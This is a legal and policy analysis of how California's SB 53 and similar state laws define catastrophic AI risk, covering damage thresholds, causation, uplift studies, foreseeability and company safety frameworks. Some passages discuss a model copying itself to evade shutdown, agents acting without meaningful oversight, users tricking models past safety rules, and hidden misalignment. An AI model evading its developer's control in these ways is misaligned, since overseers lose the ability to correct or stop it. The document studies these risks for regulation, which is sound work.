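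The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an even harder case. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

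Much of the cost came from interrupted business. Delta Air Lines reported about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, partly offset by $50 million in fuel it didn't burn. The computers were undamaged, and in most cases a technician could fix one by deleting a file. If only the repairs counted as property damage, the total would have exceeded $1 billion only if they cost more than about $118 per computer on average. No AI model caused the outage, so it could not have been a catastrophic risk. But an AI agent could deliberately cause a similar one, and the developer would have trouble telling whether a $5 billion disruption met a $1 billion threshold for property damage.

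A separate question is whether a computer counts as damaged while its owner can't use it. Standard liability insurance covers "loss of use" of property that isn't physically damaged, but SB 53 doesn't contain that phrase. In *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant* (2024), which involved a concert promoter that had closed during the pandemic, the California Supreme Court held that losing the use of a building was generally not "direct physical loss or damage". SB 53 omits the words "direct physical" and includes intangible property, so the state has a better argument than the promoter had that loss of use is damage, especially where an attack scrambles data or software.

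### No adjustment for inflation

SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have risen with California's consumer price index every year from January 2026. The $1 billion thresholds in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws are fixed. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in 2036 will be worth about $744 million in 2026 dollars, so the laws will gradually cover smaller disasters.

California's yearly review of definitions may not address this. The Department of Technology must consider the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it need not consider the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's text requires the state's new office to include any recommended updates to the act in a yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly requires similar reports from an agency there from 2029. Either agency could suggest a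 new figure, but only the state's legislature could adopt it.

### Older laws with numerical thresholds

Congress has used numbers to define qualifying events before, in laws on nuclear accidents, terrorism insurance and computer crime.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up insurance for nuclear accidents. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies responsible lose certain defences in court, such as the argument that they weren't negligent. The Commission's rules require both a substantial release of radiation and substantial harm outside the site. Harm is substantial if five or more people die or are hospitalised within 30 days and show clinical signs of radiation injury, or if there is $5 million in damage. Unlike SB 53, the rules list what damage includes, such as the cost of restoring property, loss of its use and the cost of protective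 measures.

The clearer wording did not prevent disagreement after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because radiation levels outside the plant had been too low. In 1981 the plant's owners and insurers still agreed to a $25 million settlement, most of it for economic losses. Losses to residents and businesses could reach several times the $5 million figure without triggering the special rules, because the accident also had to meet the radiation test.

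The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the federal government to sharing insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Treasury Secretary can certify an attack as an act of terrorism only if property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million. Insurers can add up their own claims, so this threshold is much easier to check than SB 53's. The disputes have been about the decision to certify. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260, and insurers complained that they didn't know whether or when it would decide. Losses under the act may well have been below $5 million, since it doesn't count health insurance, which paid for much of the victims' treatment. In 2015 Congress told the Treasury to study the certification process and set a timetable for it.

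The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is the closest comparison for the money test. Victims who want to sue usually have to show at least $5,000 of "loss" within a year. The act defines loss to include the cost of responding to an attack and restoring data, but it counts lost revenue only if it was lost "because of interruption of service". For the manufacturer above, loss would include sales lost while the factory was offline but not sales lost because the agent had passed the manufacturer's designs to a competitor. In *Nexans Wires v. Sark-USA* (2004), a company claimed revenue it had lost after former employees took its data. The court rejected the claim because the company's computers had kept working.

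Courts also disagreed about whether victims could combine losses from separate intrusions. In a 2001 case about the advertising company DoubleClick, a federal court in New York allowed victims to combine losses only if they came from a single act. Three years later, in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com*, a federal appeals court in California found no such requirement and counted losses from several intrusions. For federal prosecutions, Congress had already allowed the government to combine losses from "a related course of conduct". That phrase is close to the wording that SB 53's drafters removed.

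| | Price-Anderson Act | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5 people or $5 million, plus a radiation test | More than $5 million | $5,000 in a year | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
| Lost business | Loss of use of affected property counts | Counts if property or casualty insurance covers it | Counts if service was interrupted | Unclear |
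| Separate events | No rule for adding them | Each act needs certification | Prosecutors can add related ones; courts disagreed about private claims | Single incident only |
| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Treasury Secretary | Courts | Developer first, then courts |

Under the nuclear and terrorism laws, the official's decision is final and courts cannot review it. This reduces litigation over the numbers, but it gives one official the kind of discretion that numerical thresholds are supposed to limit. Under SB 53, no official certifies that a harm has passed the threshold. The developer makes the first judgement, and a court would consider the question only if the attorney general sued.

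Congress added a definition of "loss" to the computer crime law in 2001, after courts had spent years interpreting the undefined word. A similar definition in SB 53 could settle whether the manufacturer's $900 million in lost sales counts. California's Office of Emergency Services can't add one, because it can write rules under the act only on the use of federal reporting standards. New York's new office has broader rulemaking power and could define the term for its own state, and developers in California would probably follow that definition too.

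## Deciding whether the model contributed to the harm

An attack that kills 60 people passes SB 53's casualty threshold, but it counts as a catastrophic risk only if the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the deaths. SB 53 doesn't quantify how much of the attack must depend on the model, and attackers rarely rely on a model alone. They also use textbooks, equipment, ordinary software and other people's help.

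### Causing, enabling and contributing

The original RAISE Act and California's SB 1047 used the causal phrase "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 and the laws modelled on it use "materially contribute" instead. None of the laws defines its phrase.

Enabling something usually means making it possible, while a person can contribute to something that would have happened anyway. For example, someone who opens the vault for bank robbers enables the robbery, while someone who helps carry the bags contributes to it. SB 53 therefore probably covers weaker links between a model and a harm than SB 1047 did, although "caused" is broad enough to leave some doubt.

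"Materially" must exclude trivial contributions, or the word would add nothing. SB 53 also uses the phrases "material modifications" and "materially false", but it never sets a numerical threshold for "material" or "materially".

The contribution has to come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model. If thieves copy a model's weights from a badly protected server and use them in a deadly attack, the way the developer stored the weights may have contributed to the deaths, even though it never released the model.

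### Harm by an intervening person

In most weapons cases, somebody other than the developer decides to kill. The original RAISE Act had a special test for this. In the New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed, harm by an "intervening human actor" did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all three of these conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
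- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The second condition was the hardest to meet. If 100 million people use a chatbot, a developer can foresee that one of them might try to misuse it, but a mass killing is hardly a "probable" consequence in the ordinary sense. A strict reading could have excluded most terrorist attacks from the act, even though the act listed weapons first among the harms it covered. An earlier New York State Senate print had a much looser test, which required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm.

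The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* treats the conditions together as a robust way to limit the act to cases where the developer had made a mistake. This fits the third condition well, because a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not have met it, however much its model had helped the attacker.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removes the whole test but keeps a clause that lets a large frontier developer assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The clause doesn't specify when that argument should succeed. The Illinois General Assembly included neither the test nor the clause in its legislation.

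Without the test, an attacker's free choice probably doesn't break the link between developer and harm. SB 53's weapons item covers a model that provides "assistance", which implies that someone else carries out the attack. If that person's decision always broke the link, the item would cover almost nothing. Dropping the third condition also makes sense in a disclosure law. Whether a developer could have prevented an attack matters for blame, but a developer should also plan for attacks it can't fully prevent.

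### Three tests for a cause

Courts have several ways to decide whether an act caused a harm. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the substantial-factor test, the act must have played an important enough part in bringing about the harm. A contributing cause only has to play some part.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) compares all three. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in 2010 after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. He also had other drugs in his body, including oxycodone. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. One thought his death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received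 the 20-year mandatory minimum sentence that applies when death results from the drug.

The Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction, holding that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause. In the Court's example, a baseball team's 1–0 victory results from its only home run, but a 5–2 victory does not result from an early home run that made no difference to the outcome.

Six justices also joined a passage about how uncertain the government's test was. The government had conceded that some contributions were too small to count, but it couldn't say how large one had to be. The justices asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, and continued: "Fifteen percent? Five? Who knows." They also noted that courts using such tests had applied them very differently.

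*Burrage* supports both sides of the argument over whether SB 53 requires a but-for cause. The Court observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test, and California's legislature wrote "contribute". The Court also cited an 1893 Texas case in which an act that "contributed materially" to a result was a cause even if other acts would have produced the result on their own. Both points suggest that SB 53 doesn't require a but-for cause. But without that requirement, SB 53's wording has the same uncertainty that troubled the six justices.

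*Burrage* applies only partly to SB 53, because it was a criminal case in which the defendant faced 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and courts resolve unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. SB 53 carries civil penalties, for which the state would normally have to show only that its case was more likely true than not. The decision also interprets a federal statute, so California courts needn't follow it when they read a state law. The passage on uncertainty was also secondary in *Burrage* itself, where the U.S. Supreme Court called its policy discussion "beside the point" because the statute's wording settled the matter.

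A California court would more likely start from the state's own civil law. The standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. That is fairly close to "materially contribute". But an optional sentence in the instruction applies the but-for test, saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

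### One attack under each test

Suppose a person with some laboratory training spends months preparing a biological attack. The attacker uses textbooks, published papers, a specialised design program and a frontier model, which answers hundreds of questions. The attack kills 60 people. Experts later estimate that someone with this training would have had a 20 percent chance of success without the model and a 30 percent chance with it.

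Out of 100 such attackers, 30 would succeed with the model. If the model never made anyone fail, 20 of those would have succeeded without it. The chance that this attacker needed the model is therefore:

(30 − 20) ÷ 30 ≈ 33 percent

The state would lose under the but-for test, because the attack would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. To win on statistics alone, the state would have to show that the model had more than doubled the chance of success, for instance from 20 to 45 percent. Under a contributing-cause test, the state would probably win with the original figures.

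Evidence about this particular attacker could change the result:

| What the evidence shows | But-for cause | Substantial factor | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was stuck until the model found a mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model raised the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| The attacker would have succeeded two months later without the model | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
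| The attacker ignored all the model's answers | No | No | No |

In the third row, the answer depends on how the court describes the harm. Without the model, an attack of the same kind would still have taken place two months later, but different people would have been there, so those 60 people would probably not have died.

The choice of test can also affect the casualty count. Suppose an attacker could have killed 45 people without the model, and the model's advice raised the toll to 60. Under a strict but-for test, only 15 deaths depend on the model, well below the threshold. Under a contribution test, the model contributed to a single attack that killed 60. The state could also argue that the attack would not have exceeded the threshold without the model.

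SB 53 is best read as requiring a contribution that is more than trivial but need not be a but-for cause. This reading follows the ordinary meaning of "contribute" and suits a developer that has to write its framework before any attack. The developer can't know whether a future attacker will be one of the 10 who needed the model or one of the 20 who didn't. It can only estimate how much the model improves an attacker's chances and decide whether an extra 10 percentage points is material. That question is separate from whether the risk of an attack is itself foreseeable and material.

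### What the exclusions remove

Some of the model's help may not count, because SB 53 excludes risks from information that is public in a substantially similar form. Suppose 90 percent of the answers in the example restated published material, and the rest diagnosed problems the attacker described having with their own work. The exclusion covers the restated material but not the diagnoses, because published sources don't diagnose that attacker's particular mistakes.

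SB 53 doesn't specify how to treat a mixture of public and non-public answers. The natural approach is to set aside the public ones and decide whether the rest materially contributed. That leaves little to consider if the attacker could have managed with textbooks alone, but if the attacker was stuck until the model diagnosed a problem, the most important answer, the diagnosis, still counts.

Under this approach, if a model saves an attacker a year of searching for facts that are all public, the exclusion for public information may remove the model's whole contribution, even if the attacker would otherwise have given up. The result could differ if a court treats the model's combination of those facts as something new. When a website publishes a chatbot's answers, it is also unclear whether the public source is the website or the foundation model that wrote the text.

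The exclusion for other software helps the developer less, even though the attacker in the example also used a design program. It applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", so the developer still has to determine whether the model materially contributed.

SB 1047 had a more useful exclusion for harm caused by a model in combination with other software. It applied if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm. A developer could have examined whether its model had written code for the design program or had only answered questions alongside it. SB 53's exclusion doesn't mention the model's contribution to the other software's ability.

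The circular wording refers to harm "caused by" a model that did not materially contribute to it, so the drafters apparently thought a model could be one of the causes without contributing materially. This supports reading "materially" as setting a real minimum level of contribution.

### What uplift studies can prove

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". They measure it by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't.

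In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

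Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed. A difference of one person means very little. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell culture task, for example, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

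The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that the models had multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35. The share of successes that needed the model is 1 − 1 ÷ ratio, the same calculation as in the worked case:

- At 1.32, about 24 percent of successes needed the model.
- At 2.35, about 57 percent did.
- At 0.69, the models made success less likely.

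The range therefore includes values on both sides of the but-for line. The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the state would need to show an effect close to that size to win on statistics. A developer could not reasonably cite the trial as proof that its model contributes nothing.

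The trial offers better evidence of smaller contributions. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without them. Helping an attacker get further could matter under a contributing-cause test, although an attack that still fails causes no deaths.

The attacker in the worked case also differs from these participants. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so a model might help them more. The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users keep improving.

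That warning already looks justified. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. This held participants back, as did their lack of hands-on skill. The advice of 2026 models is more accurate, so a developer can't assume that a 2025 result describes its current model.

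Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). If a model raised the chance of a successful attack by the same factor, about 76 percent of successes would depend on it. But answering questions correctly is only part of an attack, and the laboratory trial shows how much of the advantage can disappear when people do the work by hand. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got better results.

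Evidence on the newest models is less direct. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in November, including one that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. Such a test has no comparison group of people working without the model, so it can't show how much difference the model makes to an attacker.

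Even a perfect uplift study would not match SB 53's wording exactly. Giving the comparison group internet access roughly reflects the exclusion for public information, because the study then measures what a model adds to public sources. But the study still counts time saved in finding public facts as uplift, which the exclusion may rule out. Studies also measure average effects, which are useful to a developer planning ahead. After an attack, the attacker's conversations with the model would usually be better evidence of what the model contributed.

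SB 53 partly lets developers decide how much uplift counts. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer could choose a doubling of a novice's chance of success, or any other figure, and the act doesn't require state approval.

### Undefined words in the conduct list

Each of the three kinds of conduct on SB 53's list also contains a phrase that the act doesn't define.

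The weapons item requires "expert-level assistance", which could describe the quality of the answers or their effect on the user. Hong and colleagues note that leading models had outperformed experts on biology tests before the trial began, yet novices using such models rarely finished the work. A model could meet the first reading even if the user then failed, but to meet the second it would have to bring the user close to what an expert could do. The first reading fits the words better, because "expert-level" describes the assistance. A court would still have to decide whether hundreds of fairly basic answers could add up to expert-level assistance when no single answer reached that level.

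The "precise instructions" in SB 1047's cyberattack item were a different test, because precise instructions can be simple and expert advice can be general.

The second item covers cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose an AI agent takes 6,000 actions over a weekend while its user reads 12 short summaries and approves each one without checking it. SB 1047's item on autonomous crimes referred to "limited" oversight, which would clearly have described this case. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that approving 12 summaries is meaningful supervision, and the state could argue that a person who checks nothing is not supervising.

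The word "or" favours the developer, because conduct with "no" oversight, intervention or supervision ordinarily lacks all three. Any one of them, if meaningful, would therefore take the conduct outside the item. SB 53 also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a thief sets an agent loose and never looks at it again, but an employee of the developer watches its activity and fails to stop it, the employee's monitoring might count as oversight. The same problem arises with a developer's own tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

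The last item is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The clearest example is a model that copies itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. It is less clear whether a model evades control when a user tricks it into ignoring its safety rules, because the model is escaping its developer's restrictions but doing what its user wants. If this counted as evading control, many cases of deliberate misuse would count too, and the developer would no longer need to consider whether the assistance was expert-level or whether a human was supervising. The better reading is that the user, not the model, evaded the developer's control.

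In the opposite case, a model refuses a user's order because its developer trained it to refuse. A court would probably not call that evasion, even though the model is literally outside its user's control, because the developer's control is working as intended.

The item doesn't mention intent or deception either. SB 53 refers to "deceptive techniques" in its list of reportable incidents, so the legislature could have used a similar phrase here. An agent that keeps running after a stop command because of a software fault might therefore count, although "evading" suggests something more purposeful than a fault. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer may have no control left for it to evade, leaving only the control of whoever is running the copy.

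## Judging whether a risk is foreseeable and material

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" as well as large enough in scale. A developer may therefore accept that its model would contribute to an attack killing 60 people and still conclude that the attack isn't a catastrophic risk. The act sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but not for its probability.

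Suppose a developer is considering two ways that attackers could misuse its model in the next year:

| Attack | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths (chance × deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas in a train station | 1 percent | 60 | 0.6 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.001 percent | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Both attacks pass the casualty threshold. The gas attack is 1,000 times as likely, but the pandemic has about 17 times the expected deaths. SB 53 doesn't settle whether either risk is material.

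Britain's Health and Safety Executive provides an example of a probability threshold. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02 percent. The gas attack is 50 times as likely as that, while the pandemic is only a twentieth as likely. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the AI policy institute IAPS, gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. The pandemic would fall below that threshold too, although it is much worse than the gas attack.

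To apply a numerical threshold, a developer would also have to decide whether to measure the chance over a year or over a model's whole life, and how finely to divide the risks, because SB 53 specifies neither. A developer that treats anything below 0.1 percent as immaterial could split a 1 percent risk of a biological attack into 20 risks of 0.05 percent, one for each pathogen, and disregard them all. A court would probably reject such an obvious manoeuvre, but any list of scenarios involves some choice about where to divide them.

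### What makes a risk material

Securities law bars companies from misleading investors about material facts, so courts have had to decide when an uncertain event is material. Basic, an industrial manufacturer, held merger talks with another company from 1976 and publicly denied them three times before announcing the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. A lower court in another case had held that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure.

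In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and magnitude. A merger matters so much to a small company that early talks can be material even though many fail.

This approach would help the state argue that the pandemic counts. If a 1 percent chance of 60 deaths is just enough to be material, and expected deaths are the measure, a million deaths would be material at a much lower probability:

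0.6 expected deaths ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = 0.00006 percent, or about one in 1.7 million

The pandemic's 0.001 percent chance is well above that. But *Basic* doesn't give the starting figure, and the Court chose not to set a fixed line. It accepted that a bright-line rule is "easier to follow than a standard that requires the exercise of judgment", but held that this didn't justify ignoring the purpose of the securities laws.

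In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court again rejected a bright-line test for materiality. Doctors had told Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy, that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that such reports couldn't be material unless they were statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. Similarly, a few alarming test results could be enough for an AI developer to have a material risk.

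Securities law tests whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, but SB 53 has no equivalent of that investor. The better reading of "material" in SB 53 weighs both a harm's probability and its size. This fits the act's findings, in which the California Legislature refers to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A developer could argue that "material" refers only to probability, because the definition already deals with size through its casualty and damage thresholds, but that reading could require a plan for the gas attack and none for the pandemic.

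### What makes a risk foreseeable

In negligence law, an event can be foreseeable without being probable. Charles Bigbee was in a roadside telephone booth when a drunk driver's car hit it. Another car had struck a booth in the same place about 20 months earlier. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable. Under the court's test, a risk is foreseeable if it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a reasonably thoughtful person to take into account.

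SB 53 doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk. In negligence cases, courts judge specialists by what competent specialists know, plus anything more they know themselves. A court taking that approach would compare a frontier developer with other frontier developers and also consider its private test results. If its testers found in March that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer couldn't claim in April that the risk was unforeseeable just because outsiders didn't know about it.

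Courts also try to judge foresight by what people could have known at the time, not by what happened later. But a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year, so it has to keep its knowledge of risks current. A risk that nobody could reasonably have predicted in January may be foreseeable by June if a competitor's model has caused a similar incident. California already alleges, under its older laws, that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack.

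It is harder to say whether a harm that has never happened can be foreseeable, and California's courts have changed how much weight they give to similar past incidents. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), a doctor sued after someone shot him in the hospital's car park. The California Supreme Court refused to require earlier similar incidents, partly because the first victim would then always lose. Eight years later, in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza*, the same court held that a shopping centre had to hire security guards only if violent crime was highly foreseeable, which would rarely be true without similar past crimes.

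Later decisions reconcile the two cases by requiring less foreseeability when the precaution is less burdensome. This helps the state, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess, plan and disclose, which is much less burdensome than withholding a model. The act's findings also list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophic risk. A developer would have trouble arguing that any of these categories was unforeseeable, though it could still dispute a particular scenario.

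A developer's own publications could make it even harder to argue that a risk was unforeseeable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After that announcement, OpenAI could hardly claim that a large autonomous cyberattack was unforeseeable, though the paper doesn't show how likely one is.

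### Estimating the chance of something new

The absence of past disasters is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose frontier models have been in use for a combined 100 model-years without an attack that killed more than 50 people. If the risk of such an attack were 1 percent per model-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the risk were 3 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent. Ruling out a risk of 0.001 percent by the same 5 percent standard would take about 300,000 model-years without an attack.

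Developers therefore have to build estimates from parts. One might reason that there is a 5 percent chance this year that a capable group will try to use its model for a biological attack, a 20 percent chance that the group will get past the safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that the attack will then succeed:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Each of those figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The true risk could therefore range from about 0.004 percent, if all three are too high by that much, to 2.7 percent, if all three are too low. Two careful experts could start from the same tests, agree on a cut-off of 0.1 percent, and still disagree about whether the risk was material.

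Describing the risk in words avoids false precision but makes the estimate harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" in its models. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Such phrases as "very unlikely" can conceal large disagreements. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

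### How developers define the harm

Developers make the first decision about which risks to address. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. This threshold describes what the model can do, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people try, how well the safeguards work and whether the attackers can get materials.

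The reference to capabilities that "could pose" a risk suggests that a developer should first assess the model without its safeguards. Otherwise the developer could treat a dangerous model as harmless because of its filters, then leave those filters out of the framework. OpenAI instead bases its release decision on residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The company considers "the scale and probability of harm" but doesn't say what probability is acceptable. In some cases, it also treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it can't rule that out, which is sensible when tests are uncertain.

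*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published safety policies. Several of the policies predate SB 53 and define the harm quite differently from the act.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet California's and Europe's rules, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses as examples of severe harm. Unlike California's threshold, the figure of 50 does not include serious injuries. A gas attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would therefore exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. This may make little practical difference, because OpenAI does not present its figures as the minimum for severe harm.

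The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold. It reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is about 40 times California's casualty figure. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. The Astra announcement two weeks later still relied on it.

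Anthropic also separates its legal and voluntary policies. When it published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53, it said that its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary and could differ from the law. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its yardstick for new chemical and biological weapons is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, which caused more than seven million reported deaths. The 2023 version used figures closer to OpenAI's, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

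Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, uses the phrase "severe harm". The previous version, from September 2025, derived its capability levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) described a level for manipulative models that could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected harm" combines probability and magnitude, much as *Basic* does.

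Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* also described the harm in words, as devastating, large-scale and potentially irreversible effects on humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared version 1.1 of the framework, from July 2025, with other companies' policies.

| Document | Term | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
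| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, voluntary framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Existential threats or global destabilisation, for example |
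| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe harm | Described in words |
| Meta, July 2025 | Catastrophic outcome | Devastating, large-scale effects on humanity |

A company can define catastrophic risk however it likes in a voluntary policy, but a framework under SB 53 must cover catastrophic risks as the act defines them. A large developer that planned only for disasters on the scale of COVID-19 would leave out the gas attack and probably break the law. It has much more freedom over probability, because it can use the act's figure of 50 people and still decide for itself that a 1 percent chance is immaterial.

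### Whether companies should decide

The main argument for this arrangement is that companies know their models best. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to use that expertise while government bodies check the companies' claims. They also expect the disclosures to give legislators better evidence for later laws. A developer can revise a threshold within weeks of discovering a new capability, while a legislature might need a year. If the change is material, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

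The objection is that numerical thresholds were supposed to limit discretion, but here the discretion has moved from officials to the companies they regulate. Suppose two large developers have models with the same 0.5 percent risk of a deadly attack. One treats any risk above 0.1 percent as material and promises strict safeguards. The other sets that threshold at 1 percent and promises none. If both then release their models without safeguards, the first has broken its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Penalizing the second would be much harder, because the state would have to show that the company's framework was itself inadequate, so companies have a reason to promise less.

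Outside checks can help only if they examine the threshold itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a July 2025 draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the audits would have tested whether a developer followed its own protocols. An auditor could have confirmed that the second company applied its 1 percent cut-off correctly without assessing whether the cut-off was appropriate. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises Google DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

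European rules go further on paper by requiring companies that sign the EU's code of practice to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The companies still choose the thresholds, but outsiders can at least compare them.

In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "self-assessment is not enough". It wants independent evaluators to publish their own view of each risk and say where they disagree with the developer. The proposal keeps the phrase "foreseeable and material" without specifying a probability. One of its options for limiting government power would bar an agency from acting on its own risk assessment, so much of the judgement would be left to the evaluators.

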